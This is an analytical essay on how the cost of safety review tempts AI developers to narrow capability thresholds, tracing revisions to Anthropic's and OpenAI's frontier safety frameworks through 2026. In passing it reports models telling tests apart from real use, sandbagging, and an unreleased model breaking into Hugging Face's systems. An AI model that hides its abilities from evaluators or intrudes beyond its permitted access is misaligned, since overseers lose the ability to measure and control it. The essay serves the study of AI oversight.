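# Incentives to narrow what counts as dangerous when oversight is costly

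## How the cost of review puts pressure on the definition of danger

Rules about dangerous projects usually require slow or expensive review only for projects that an organisation has classified as dangerous. This spares the harmless majority, but it also means that whoever pays for the review saves money whenever a dangerous project is left out of that class. Suppose an AI company has promised to put strong safeguards around any model that could coach a novice through building a biological weapon. The safeguards take months of work, and the company itself tests whether a model has this ability. A negative result lets it release the model at once instead of months later.

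Here, the ability to coach a novice is a review trigger, meaning a condition that requires extra checks, safeguards or permission. The models, products or projects to which a trigger applies form the sensitive category. Narrowing is any change in wording, labelling, testing or design that leaves fewer dangerous things in that category. Correction is the removal of things that were never dangerous enough to need the review. Both shrink the category and save the company money, so an outsider who sees only the smaller category cannot tell which has happened. Narrowing can also happen without anyone lying. A team with a release date may read an ambiguous result generously, or stop looking once it has the answer it hoped for, and still believe it is being reasonable.

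### If-then commitments in AI

AI companies make promises of this kind in frontier safety frameworks, where developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models publish which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Each framework is based on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such documents, defines these as the points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

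The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls these promises "if-then commitments". A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development until they are. The paper's example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, which might mean more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may keep it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

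The if-then commitment is a compromise that doesn't require people to agree first on when, or whether, models will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon too, while those who expect them late or never agree to little more than a programme of tests. But since nearly all the expense depends on the "if" condition being met, anyone who wants to avoid that expense will try to narrow the condition.

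The developer usually decides whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, and few outsiders check that decision. Bengio and colleagues found that external assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks remain limited and that no standardised outside audits exist. They also report the argument that developers' incentives are poorly suited to thorough risk assessment. The Carnegie Endowment primer favours if-then commitments but concedes that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

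### Four ways to narrow

Rewording changes the definition itself. In the Carnegie case, someone could raise the 10% to 30%, or cut the imagined attacker's budget from $50,000 to $5,000, and models would leave the sensitive category even though the models had not changed. Only the people who own the document can do this. In a company, policy staff draft the change and executives or the board approve it; in law, a legislature or an agency makes the change. When the document is public, rewording is the most visible of the four ways, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. The change is much harder to see when the definition's wording stays the same and only an internal guide to applying it is revised.

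Relabelling changes the description of an item but not the definition of danger. For example, a project lead might call a new model an update to an old one, or an employer with 52 staff might write 49 on a form. Whoever fills in the form can do this. That person may be quite junior, and senior management may never hear of it. An outsider can catch it only by measuring the item independently.

Developers can test less through evaluation scoping, the choice of which models to test, when, for what, and with how much effort. The Carnegie Endowment primer shows how much that effort can vary. The ideal test for its weapons threshold, which nobody can run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. A developer could approximate this with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in pathogen, which would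 be expensive and take months. It could have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel to learn which steps defeat novices, then build quicker tests from the transcripts. Or it could ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which was the usual practice in 2024. A poor score on easy questions is decent evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, but a good score settles little, so the developer then needs a more expensive test.

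Even the same test can give different results, because a model that looks incapable may show the ability once researchers prompt it differently, give it tools or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Getting the best performance out of a model takes skilled people and time, and the managers who set the budget and the release date control both. Testing less is therefore the hardest of the four to see from outside, since the statement "we found no evidence of the capability" stays true however briefly the team looked. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a team that makes a full effort may miss a dangerous ability.

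Engineers and product managers can also design a product to fall just below the threshold. Few outsiders can tell why it was designed that way. Sometimes this is what the rule was meant to achieve, because if danger rises with the quantity the rule measures, a product kept below the threshold is safer. It counts as narrowing when the measured quantity falls but the danger does not. The legal term for this is perimeter arbitrage, which means moving or reshaping an activity so that it falls outside the regulatory perimeter (the legal line between activities a rule covers and those it does not) while its risk stays much the same. Banks did this before 2008 with conduits, legally separate companies that held assets beyond the reach of most capital rules.

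### When review pays

A simple model shows how strong the pressure is and what would relieve it. Suppose an item is dangerous with probability p and reviewing it costs C. If the item is dangerous and nobody reviews it, the decider bears a loss L, which review would always avert. The expected loss from skipping review is pL, so review is worthwhile for the decider when pL > C, or equivalently when p is above the cutoff C/L.

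Suppose a review costs 10, including delay and ground lost to competitors. If a dangerous item goes unreviewed, the firm itself loses 50 through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while society as a whole loses 1,000. The firm would then want to review only items with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, while society would want to review everything above 1%. For an item with a 10% chance, skipping the review saves 10, but the expected loss is 5 for the firm and 100 for society.

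A review trigger takes this choice away from the firm, because everything in the sensitive category must be reviewed, whatever the firm's own cutoff. But removing the 10% item from the category is still worth 5 to the firm, so it can sensibly spend up to 5 on lawyers, redesign or arguments about the definition. In general, the firm gains C − pL by removing an item. This gain is largest for the items least likely to be dangerous, so many complaints about any category will concern items that do not belong in it. The gain reaches zero only when the probability of danger is 20%, far into the range where society wants the review.

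The cost of safeguards widens the gap between the firm's cutoff and society's. Under a frontier safety framework, a firm that gets a positive finding must also pay S for the protections that prevent the harm. Review is then worth its cost when p(L − S) > C. With S at 30, the firm's cutoff rises from 20% to 50%, while society's rises only from 1% to about 1.03%. With S at 50 or more, no probability is high enough to justify review for the firm. If it considers only its own finances, it would rather not know about the danger, and it is most tempted to cut back on tests.

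Three levers can bring the firm's cutoff down.

| Situation | Review cost C | Loss to the decider L | Cutoff C/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm decides | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Firm decides, cheaper review | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Firm decides, larger private loss | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| A decider who counts the whole social loss | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Making review ten times cheaper lowers the firm's cutoff as much as making its private loss ten times larger. Cheaper review also has the political advantage that nobody objects to it. But it lowers society's cutoff as well, from 1% to 0.1%, so the firm still tolerates twenty times the probability that society would. That ratio depends only on the two losses, 1,000 for society and 50 for the firm. Liability and fines can raise the firm's loss, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, which is a small part of the damage from a true catastrophe.

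Changing who decides can close the gap fully, but the result depends heavily on what the new decider stands to lose. A regulator who is blamed for disasters and loses nothing from delay has a cutoff of zero and will want to review everything. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays is indirectly affected by the firm's costs.

### Sharp lines and crowding

So far this section has treated the cost of review as the same for every item. In practice, review is often triggered by a threshold, and the full cost applies as soon as an item crosses it. Economists call such a jump a notch. Suppose each extra point of some capability earns a developer 1, and crossing the threshold costs 10. A developer that would have stopped three points above the threshold now does better to stop just below it, giving up 3 to save 10. Only developers that planned to go more than ten points past the threshold will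 cross it, so developers cluster just below it and leave a gap just above. If the cost instead rose by 0.5 for each point of capability, no developer would gain by dropping back.

Under frontier safety frameworks, moving a model up one risk tier can block its release entirely. In the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a "moderate" model may be released with appropriate protections, a "high" model may not be released, and development of a "critical" model stops.

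The best-known measurement of such crowding comes from French labour law, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk but has a clear threshold and very good records. At 50 employees, a French company had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and send the authorities detailed monthly reports on its labour contracts. Large dismissals also became more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records for 1995 to 2007, chiefly those of some 200,000 manufacturing firms. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but the French records show unusually many firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of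 those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

Their model finds the manager who is indifferent between stopping at 49 and growing past the line. For that manager

α·f(49) − 49w = α·f(n) − τwn − F

where α is the manager's ability, f(n) the output that n workers produce, w the wage, τ the factor by which the rules raise the cost of every worker, and F a fixed cost. The left side is the profit from stopping at 49, the right side the profit at the best size above the line. Less able managers stay at or below 49 and abler ones grow. From the shape of the crowd and the gap, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the first firms to find crossing worthwhile had about 59 employees, and that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. At the fiftieth worker the total cost jumped by about a fifth of one average yearly wage. That is a modest sum to produce such a visible spike. They put the overall loss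 at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with the caveat that the rules might bring benefits, such as fewer accidents, that the estimate leaves out.

The spike appears in tax records, where employers report their own headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, later recalculated headcount from payroll records, which list every employee and are much harder to manipulate, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms whose tax headcount was lower than their payroll headcount rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Careless bookkeeping would not explain why under-declaring by one employee became common among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on, each time by just enough to report 49.

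Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much. They argued that workers are hard to hide and that the state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. They also found that investment per worker and hours of work rose near the threshold, which suggested that firms were operating with fewer people, and they reported similar cost estimates from payroll-based data. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains why the point about inspectors is weaker than it seems. The labour code relied on a different measure of size, a full-time-equivalent count over many months that employers never had to declare and that an outside union could not compute. Inspectors therefore had no reason to look at the tax figure, and in practice firms faced no penalty for a false one. The evidence on investment is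 also ambiguous, since a firm with 52 workers that declares 49 will show more investment per declared worker even if its actual investment and workforce are unchanged. Some firms probably did hold back from hiring, but the staircase is strong evidence that much of the cluster below the threshold consisted of firms that had crossed it without reporting it.

The duties depended on the size a firm declared. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% as declared size passed 49, but hardly changed as real size passed 50. Unions looking for firms without a council could see only the declared size. Firms that under-declared grew no more slowly afterwards than similar firms that reported honestly. A cluster just below a threshold can therefore mean that people kept their projects smaller, as the rule intended, or that they under-reported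 the size, and only an independent measurement can show which.

### Rules and standards

One possible response to people crowding just under a sharp line is to make the line vaguer. Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A ban on storing more than ten litres of a solvent is a rule, and a ban on storing an unreasonable amount is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule prohibits before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard prohibits afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules tend to suit conduct that recurs often. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or elaborate. A crude rule like the ten-litre limit will cover some harmless cases, such as a careful chemist with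 eleven litres, and miss some harmful ones, such as a careless chemist with nine.

People who want to avoid review can get around a numerical threshold by designing their work to fall below it or by misreporting the number. A qualitative standard has no fixed threshold, but they can interpret it in their own favor, which leaves less evidence than misreporting a number.

Most frontier safety frameworks lean toward standards. Bengio and colleagues observe that they typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer xAI, however, ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, and Magic, a smaller company, must either run dangerous-capability tests and apply protections or halt development if a benchmark score exceeds a set number. Unlike Kaplow's legal standards, the frameworks have no court to apply them. In law, someone other than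 the driver decides whether the driving was reasonable. Under a voluntary framework, the developer writes the word "significantly" into the standard, trains the model, and then decides whether the model's help was significant.

### Telling narrowing from correction

Narrowing a category can still be right, because early categories are often too wide, and for good reasons. Because the tests are easier than the real task, the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, with developers applying safeguards when a model nears the threshold, before there is proof that it has reached it. Some models will therefore trigger safeguards without being dangerous, and others will score well only because they have memorised similar questions from their training data. The primer also predicts that many of the first tests and safeguards will look ill-conceived after a year or two of experience. An organisation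 that never revised its first list would therefore almost certainly keep some mistakes on it.

Too much review also does harm. In the model above, a hundred items that each have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous cost 1,000 to review but carry an expected social loss of 500, so society is better off leaving them unreviewed. Outside the model, over-review means that useful products arrive late, filters wrongly block researchers, and developers withhold model weights from people who would have used them well.

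With the same numbers, correction removes items with p below 1%, society's cutoff, while narrowing driven by cost removes items between 1% and 20%, which the firm would like to skip and society would not. But nobody observes p directly, and the firm, which knows most about it, wants both groups removed. Companies do not always choose the cheaper label when they could. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Perhaps their private losses were larger than a simple calculation suggests, or the safeguards were nearly ready anyway. Since other considerations can outweigh the incentive to narrow, each change needs to be judged on its own facts.

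It matters whether the definition changed before or after an item neared the threshold. A company gains little by redrawing a threshold years before any of its models could reach it, but a great deal by redrawing it a month before releasing a model that sits right at the threshold. A late change doesn't prove self-interest, because people learn most about a threshold when something approaches it. The company can show good faith by holding the current model to the old definition and applying the new one starting with the next model.

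It also matters whether the organisation produced new evidence, and whether that evidence concerns the probability of danger, p, or the cost of review, C. A trial in which novices with the model did no better than a control group is evidence about p, while an argument that the safeguards are burdensome, or that competitors do without them, concerns C. Cost is a legitimate consideration, since a higher C raises society's cutoff as well as the firm's. But in the example, the review would have to cost 200 instead of 10 for society's cutoff to reach the firm's 20%.

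It also matters whether the risk fell, either because the item changed or because the world did. For example, according to the primer, tight controls on DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If neither has changed and the evidence about the danger is no better than before, the category has narrowed while the danger has stayed the same.

The last test is who decided what counts as dangerous. A decision by the party that pays for the review deserves more scrutiny than one by a party that would suffer the harm. An outside assessor helps, especially when someone other than the firm chooses the assessor, for instance by assigning auditors at random.

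The French threshold shows how the tests work and how they can mislead. An employer who reached 52 staff and declared 49 fails all of them, because the change came after the firm crossed the line, no evidence supported it, the real headcount did not change, and the person who made the decision would have paid for the works council. In 2019 the French parliament softened the same threshold, so that some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only once a firm has exceeded it for five years in a row. This looks much more like correction, because a legislature made the decision in public and supporters could cite published research on what the threshold cost. But as Askenazy and colleagues point out, that research included the 3.4% estimate, which came mainly from headcounts that employers had declared themselves.

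## How AI companies have rewritten their danger thresholds since 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some of the companies' wording changes took models out of the sensitive category, some brought models in, and many others left the threshold roughly where it was but made it harder for outsiders to tell where that is. The companies have also changed what safeguards a dangerous model needs, which affects the category indirectly because a company will more readily label a model "dangerous" when the required safeguards are less burdensome.

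### Anthropic replaces a test score with a judgement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Models at the time were ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic set the threshold for the second criterion at passing half of a short list of tasks, where a pass meant succeeding at least one time in ten.

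Version 2, in October 2024, removed that trigger. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), autonomy became a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster work on safeguards but no longer requires ASL-3 protection. This narrowed the category of models that needed such protection. Anthropic said the old trigger had been a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed such abilities called for ASL-3. This reason concerns danger rather than cost, but the changelog contains no evidence for it. Anthropic still classed all its models as ASL-2 at the time, so none lost existing safeguards. But version 2 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

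The larger change was to the method. Version 1 had fixed the tests in advance and specified how much effort Anthropic's researchers should put into them, for instance by spending 1% of compute on elicitation (getting a model's best performance out of it). It also called for a buffer of a factor of six in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware), so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the danger. Version 2 instead called for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

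On paper, the "sufficiently far" standard can be stricter than a number, because a company that cannot show its model meets the standard has to treat the model as dangerous. But the company also decides whether its own case is good enough. The change made the category of dangerous models vaguer more than it made it narrower. Anyone with the test results could have checked whether a model passed half the tasks, but nobody outside the company can check "sufficiently far" in the same way.

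Anthropic also reviewed its compliance with version 1 and, in its public log of policy updates (2026), admitted four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others it thought better, without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

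Anthropic dealt with three of the four problems by changing the text of its policy: it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It promised to change its practice only on the fourth, the techniques missing from its tests. Relaxing a rule after breaking it invites suspicion, but the three-day delay was trivial, and the complaint that a three-month cycle led to rushed tests is believable. The missing techniques are the more serious admission, because tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged a substantial error unlikely.

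SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called version 2 a step backwards because Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. It cut the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, which moved Anthropic from "moderate" to "weak", the grade that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The criticism is right that outsiders lost precise thresholds and safeguards. It is less convincing as a claim about safety, because a precise test can still be wrong and Anthropic was cautious when it next applied the policy.

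An earlier version, 2.1, from March 2025, widened what counted as dangerous by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic called that promise needlessly complex, since dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That may be true, but the promise had ensured that Anthropic would define the tests for each level well before any model came near it, when the company had least to gain from lenient ones.

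### ASL-3 without proof that the threshold was crossed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, despite the incentive to avoid their costs. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

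The vaguer text of version 2 helped here because it required a positive argument for safety, so uncertainty counted against releasing a model without safeguards. With a pass mark, a model that scored slightly below it would have stayed outside the category. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than whether a threshold contains a number.

Anthropic's announcement of version 3 (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about its models' risk. The models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a physical laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it finished. A developer that waited for proof from such trials before applying safeguards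 would be applying them after stronger models were already out.

This is good but limited evidence against the idea that companies always choose the less burdensome label. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and had been building them for months, so by May 2025 it had done part of the work. It later called the cost of running them reasonable. We can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if the label had meant stopping for half a year.

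Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also somewhat reduced what its ASL-3 security standard required, without changing which models needed safeguards. The standard lists the kinds of thief that the company must be able to keep out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded any sophisticated insider and any insider whom a state had compromised.

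Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, that a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable for a crowd of amateurs but weaker if someone steals a single copy and posts it online, because that would also give a crowd unguarded access. The timing is another reason for doubt, since Anthropic could have applied the old standard to Claude Opus 4 and the new one to the next model.

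The two decisions made that month may be connected. In the earlier numerical example, review becomes worthwhile for the firm when the probability of danger reaches 50%. Cutting the cost of safeguards from 30 to 20 lowers that threshold to 33%. Weakening a safeguard to reduce its cost can therefore lead a company to apply it to more models. Whether this improves safety depends on how much protection the company gave up.

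### Version 3 separates plans from recommendations

Until 2026, Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the pledge with a three-column table. The first column lists capability thresholds, the second lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold regardless of what its competitors do, and the third lists recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

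The columns differ most on models that could help experts develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of these models. Under the industry column, developers would need a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require "SL4", the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Earlier versions presented security of that kind as Anthropic's own obligation.

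Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for a single company, and RAND describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible". The ambiguous tests added to the problem, because a company that cannot prove its model is dangerous has trouble persuading anyone else to act. Anthropic says it rejected the alternative of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have kept the promise but made it meaningless, and outsiders would have had more trouble noticing.

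According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic also argued that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The model of review costs predicts this pressure, since an open-ended pause could easily cost a firm more than the harm it expects to suffer itself.

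Anthropic's solution was to attach fewer consequences to a finding that a threshold has been met. That should make its threshold determinations more honest, and a little evidence is consistent with this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from November 2026 that declares the threshold for automated AI research met. But the determination was supposed to bring protection, and an accurate one that leads mostly to a published report is worth less to the public than one that leads to safeguards, if the company would really have applied them.

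Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, doubt that the old policy would have made Anthropic pause. They began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this to any case in which another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though he grants that readers could easily have thought it was binding itself.

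Still, Williams and Freund see a loss. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Breaking the old promise would also have brought public scrutiny, and Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it admits high risk in a report while defending a release. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new disclosures, which are a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if these pose significant extra risks. Anthropic writes the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that the company would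 not keep.

That is a sensible judgement about candour, but they think Anthropic could have promised more, for example by guaranteeing a minimum level of staff or funding for its safety goals.

Version 3 also added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily to the list of dangers. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a reference to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal trigger. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guess that Anthropic no longer considered these risks likely to be catastrophic. An unexplained removal deserves more suspicion than an explained one, even when the guess is plausible. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI gave its Astra model's cyber abilities the highest danger rating in its framework.

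### Small edits after version 3

Anthropic made four further revisions between April and July 2026. Several concerned its threshold for automated AI research, and one changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) applied the weapons threshold to any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, released in May, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that making such weapons now requires. Anthropic explains that without such a model, a well-resourced team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Version 3.3 also lowered the required level of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

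The new definition requires more ability from the model but covers less deadly weapons. A model that makes an expert team twice as fast at designing an extreme weapon, but cannot do the specialist's part, probably met the old definition and fails the new one. The new definition also includes a model that can replace the specialist only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, which the old one excluded. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". Models can usually help experts before they can replace them, so the stricter ability requirement may well delay when a model crosses the threshold, but nobody can tell from the text alone.

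Anthropic's new wording works against narrowing in one respect, because it measures a model's contribution against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it, find a small improvement every time, and never reach the threshold, even if the improvements added up to a large one.

Other revisions concern who checks the company. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the company withholds so much of the report that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Under version 3.4, in July, the company must show the complete report to at least 200 employees,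 rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. The company cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth. Anthropic's list of current and prior versions (2026), updated on 2 December 2026, still lists 3.4 as current and includes marked-up comparisons for the recent changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a separate section on each of the two revised thresholds.

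### OpenAI shortens its list of tracked risks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four kinds of ability: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below in every category after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

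The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only the top two risk levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the old and new texts, that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical. The wording of one requirement at High later led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

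Persuasion was the most visible category OpenAI removed. The 2023 text defined a critically persuasive model as one that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, one grade below the level that would have blocked release. In 2025 it took persuasion out of the framework, choosing instead to handle it through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may be better suited to propaganda, which causes harm through thousands of ordinary uses. But they take effect only once a model is in use, while the old category could have blocked its release.

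The removal followed from five criteria that a risk must now meet before OpenAI will track it. Zvi Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means people could not already cause the harm with existing tools. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the whole revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

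Measurability is the criterion most likely to cause trouble. It makes practical sense, because a company can't apply a threshold to something it can't measure. But it also keeps a danger out of the sensitive category until somebody builds a good test for it, and the developer has little financial reason to build one quickly. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the list includes autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Mowshowitz objects that the criteria exclude dangers nobody has identified yet, which the 2023 version had tried to treat as a separate category.

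Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of the lower grades, because they gave people a scale on which to watch a model approach the danger. One could argue that those grades did nothing, since every modern model would be at least Medium and OpenAI would release it anyway. But with only High and Critical left, the first formal warning comes at a level that costs OpenAI money.

OpenAI also made a less noticed change to its biology thresholds. In 2023, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. In 2025, OpenAI made this part of the definition of Critical and limited it to "highly dangerous" new threats, while High now covers models that help novices make known ones. A model that helps only experts could therefore have required safeguards before the change but not after it. However, OpenAI now measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in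 2021, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's, which keeps the standard from drifting as models improve.

### When a rival releases first

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions in the announcement: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

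A sound argument supports such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous advice from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same advice adds less harm than the first did. But every developer can reason this way about every other. Once one company has released an unprotected model, each of the others can lower its safeguards slightly and correctly say that it has added little harm. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

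Anthropic's escape clause rested on the same reasoning. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three frameworks therefore made at least some protection depend on what competitors did. Such clauses change how a company responds to danger without changing how it defines danger, so a reader who compares only the thresholds will miss them.

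### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was fully rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

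OpenAI was now rewriting its definition of danger while one of its models, Astra, was at the threshold, when a company has the most to gain from narrowing the definition. Its safety measures were a large burden. OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of that being monitored. Yet it added monitoring and isolation before changing the definition. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical under the existing framework, as a company acting in good faith would.

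No replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but it describes practice and is not a new framework.

OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control, and for harmful manipulation. The last of these overlaps heavily with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The European code of practice brought the subject back by requiring companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation. However, OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and listing the risk again doesn't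 guarantee equally strong safeguards.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

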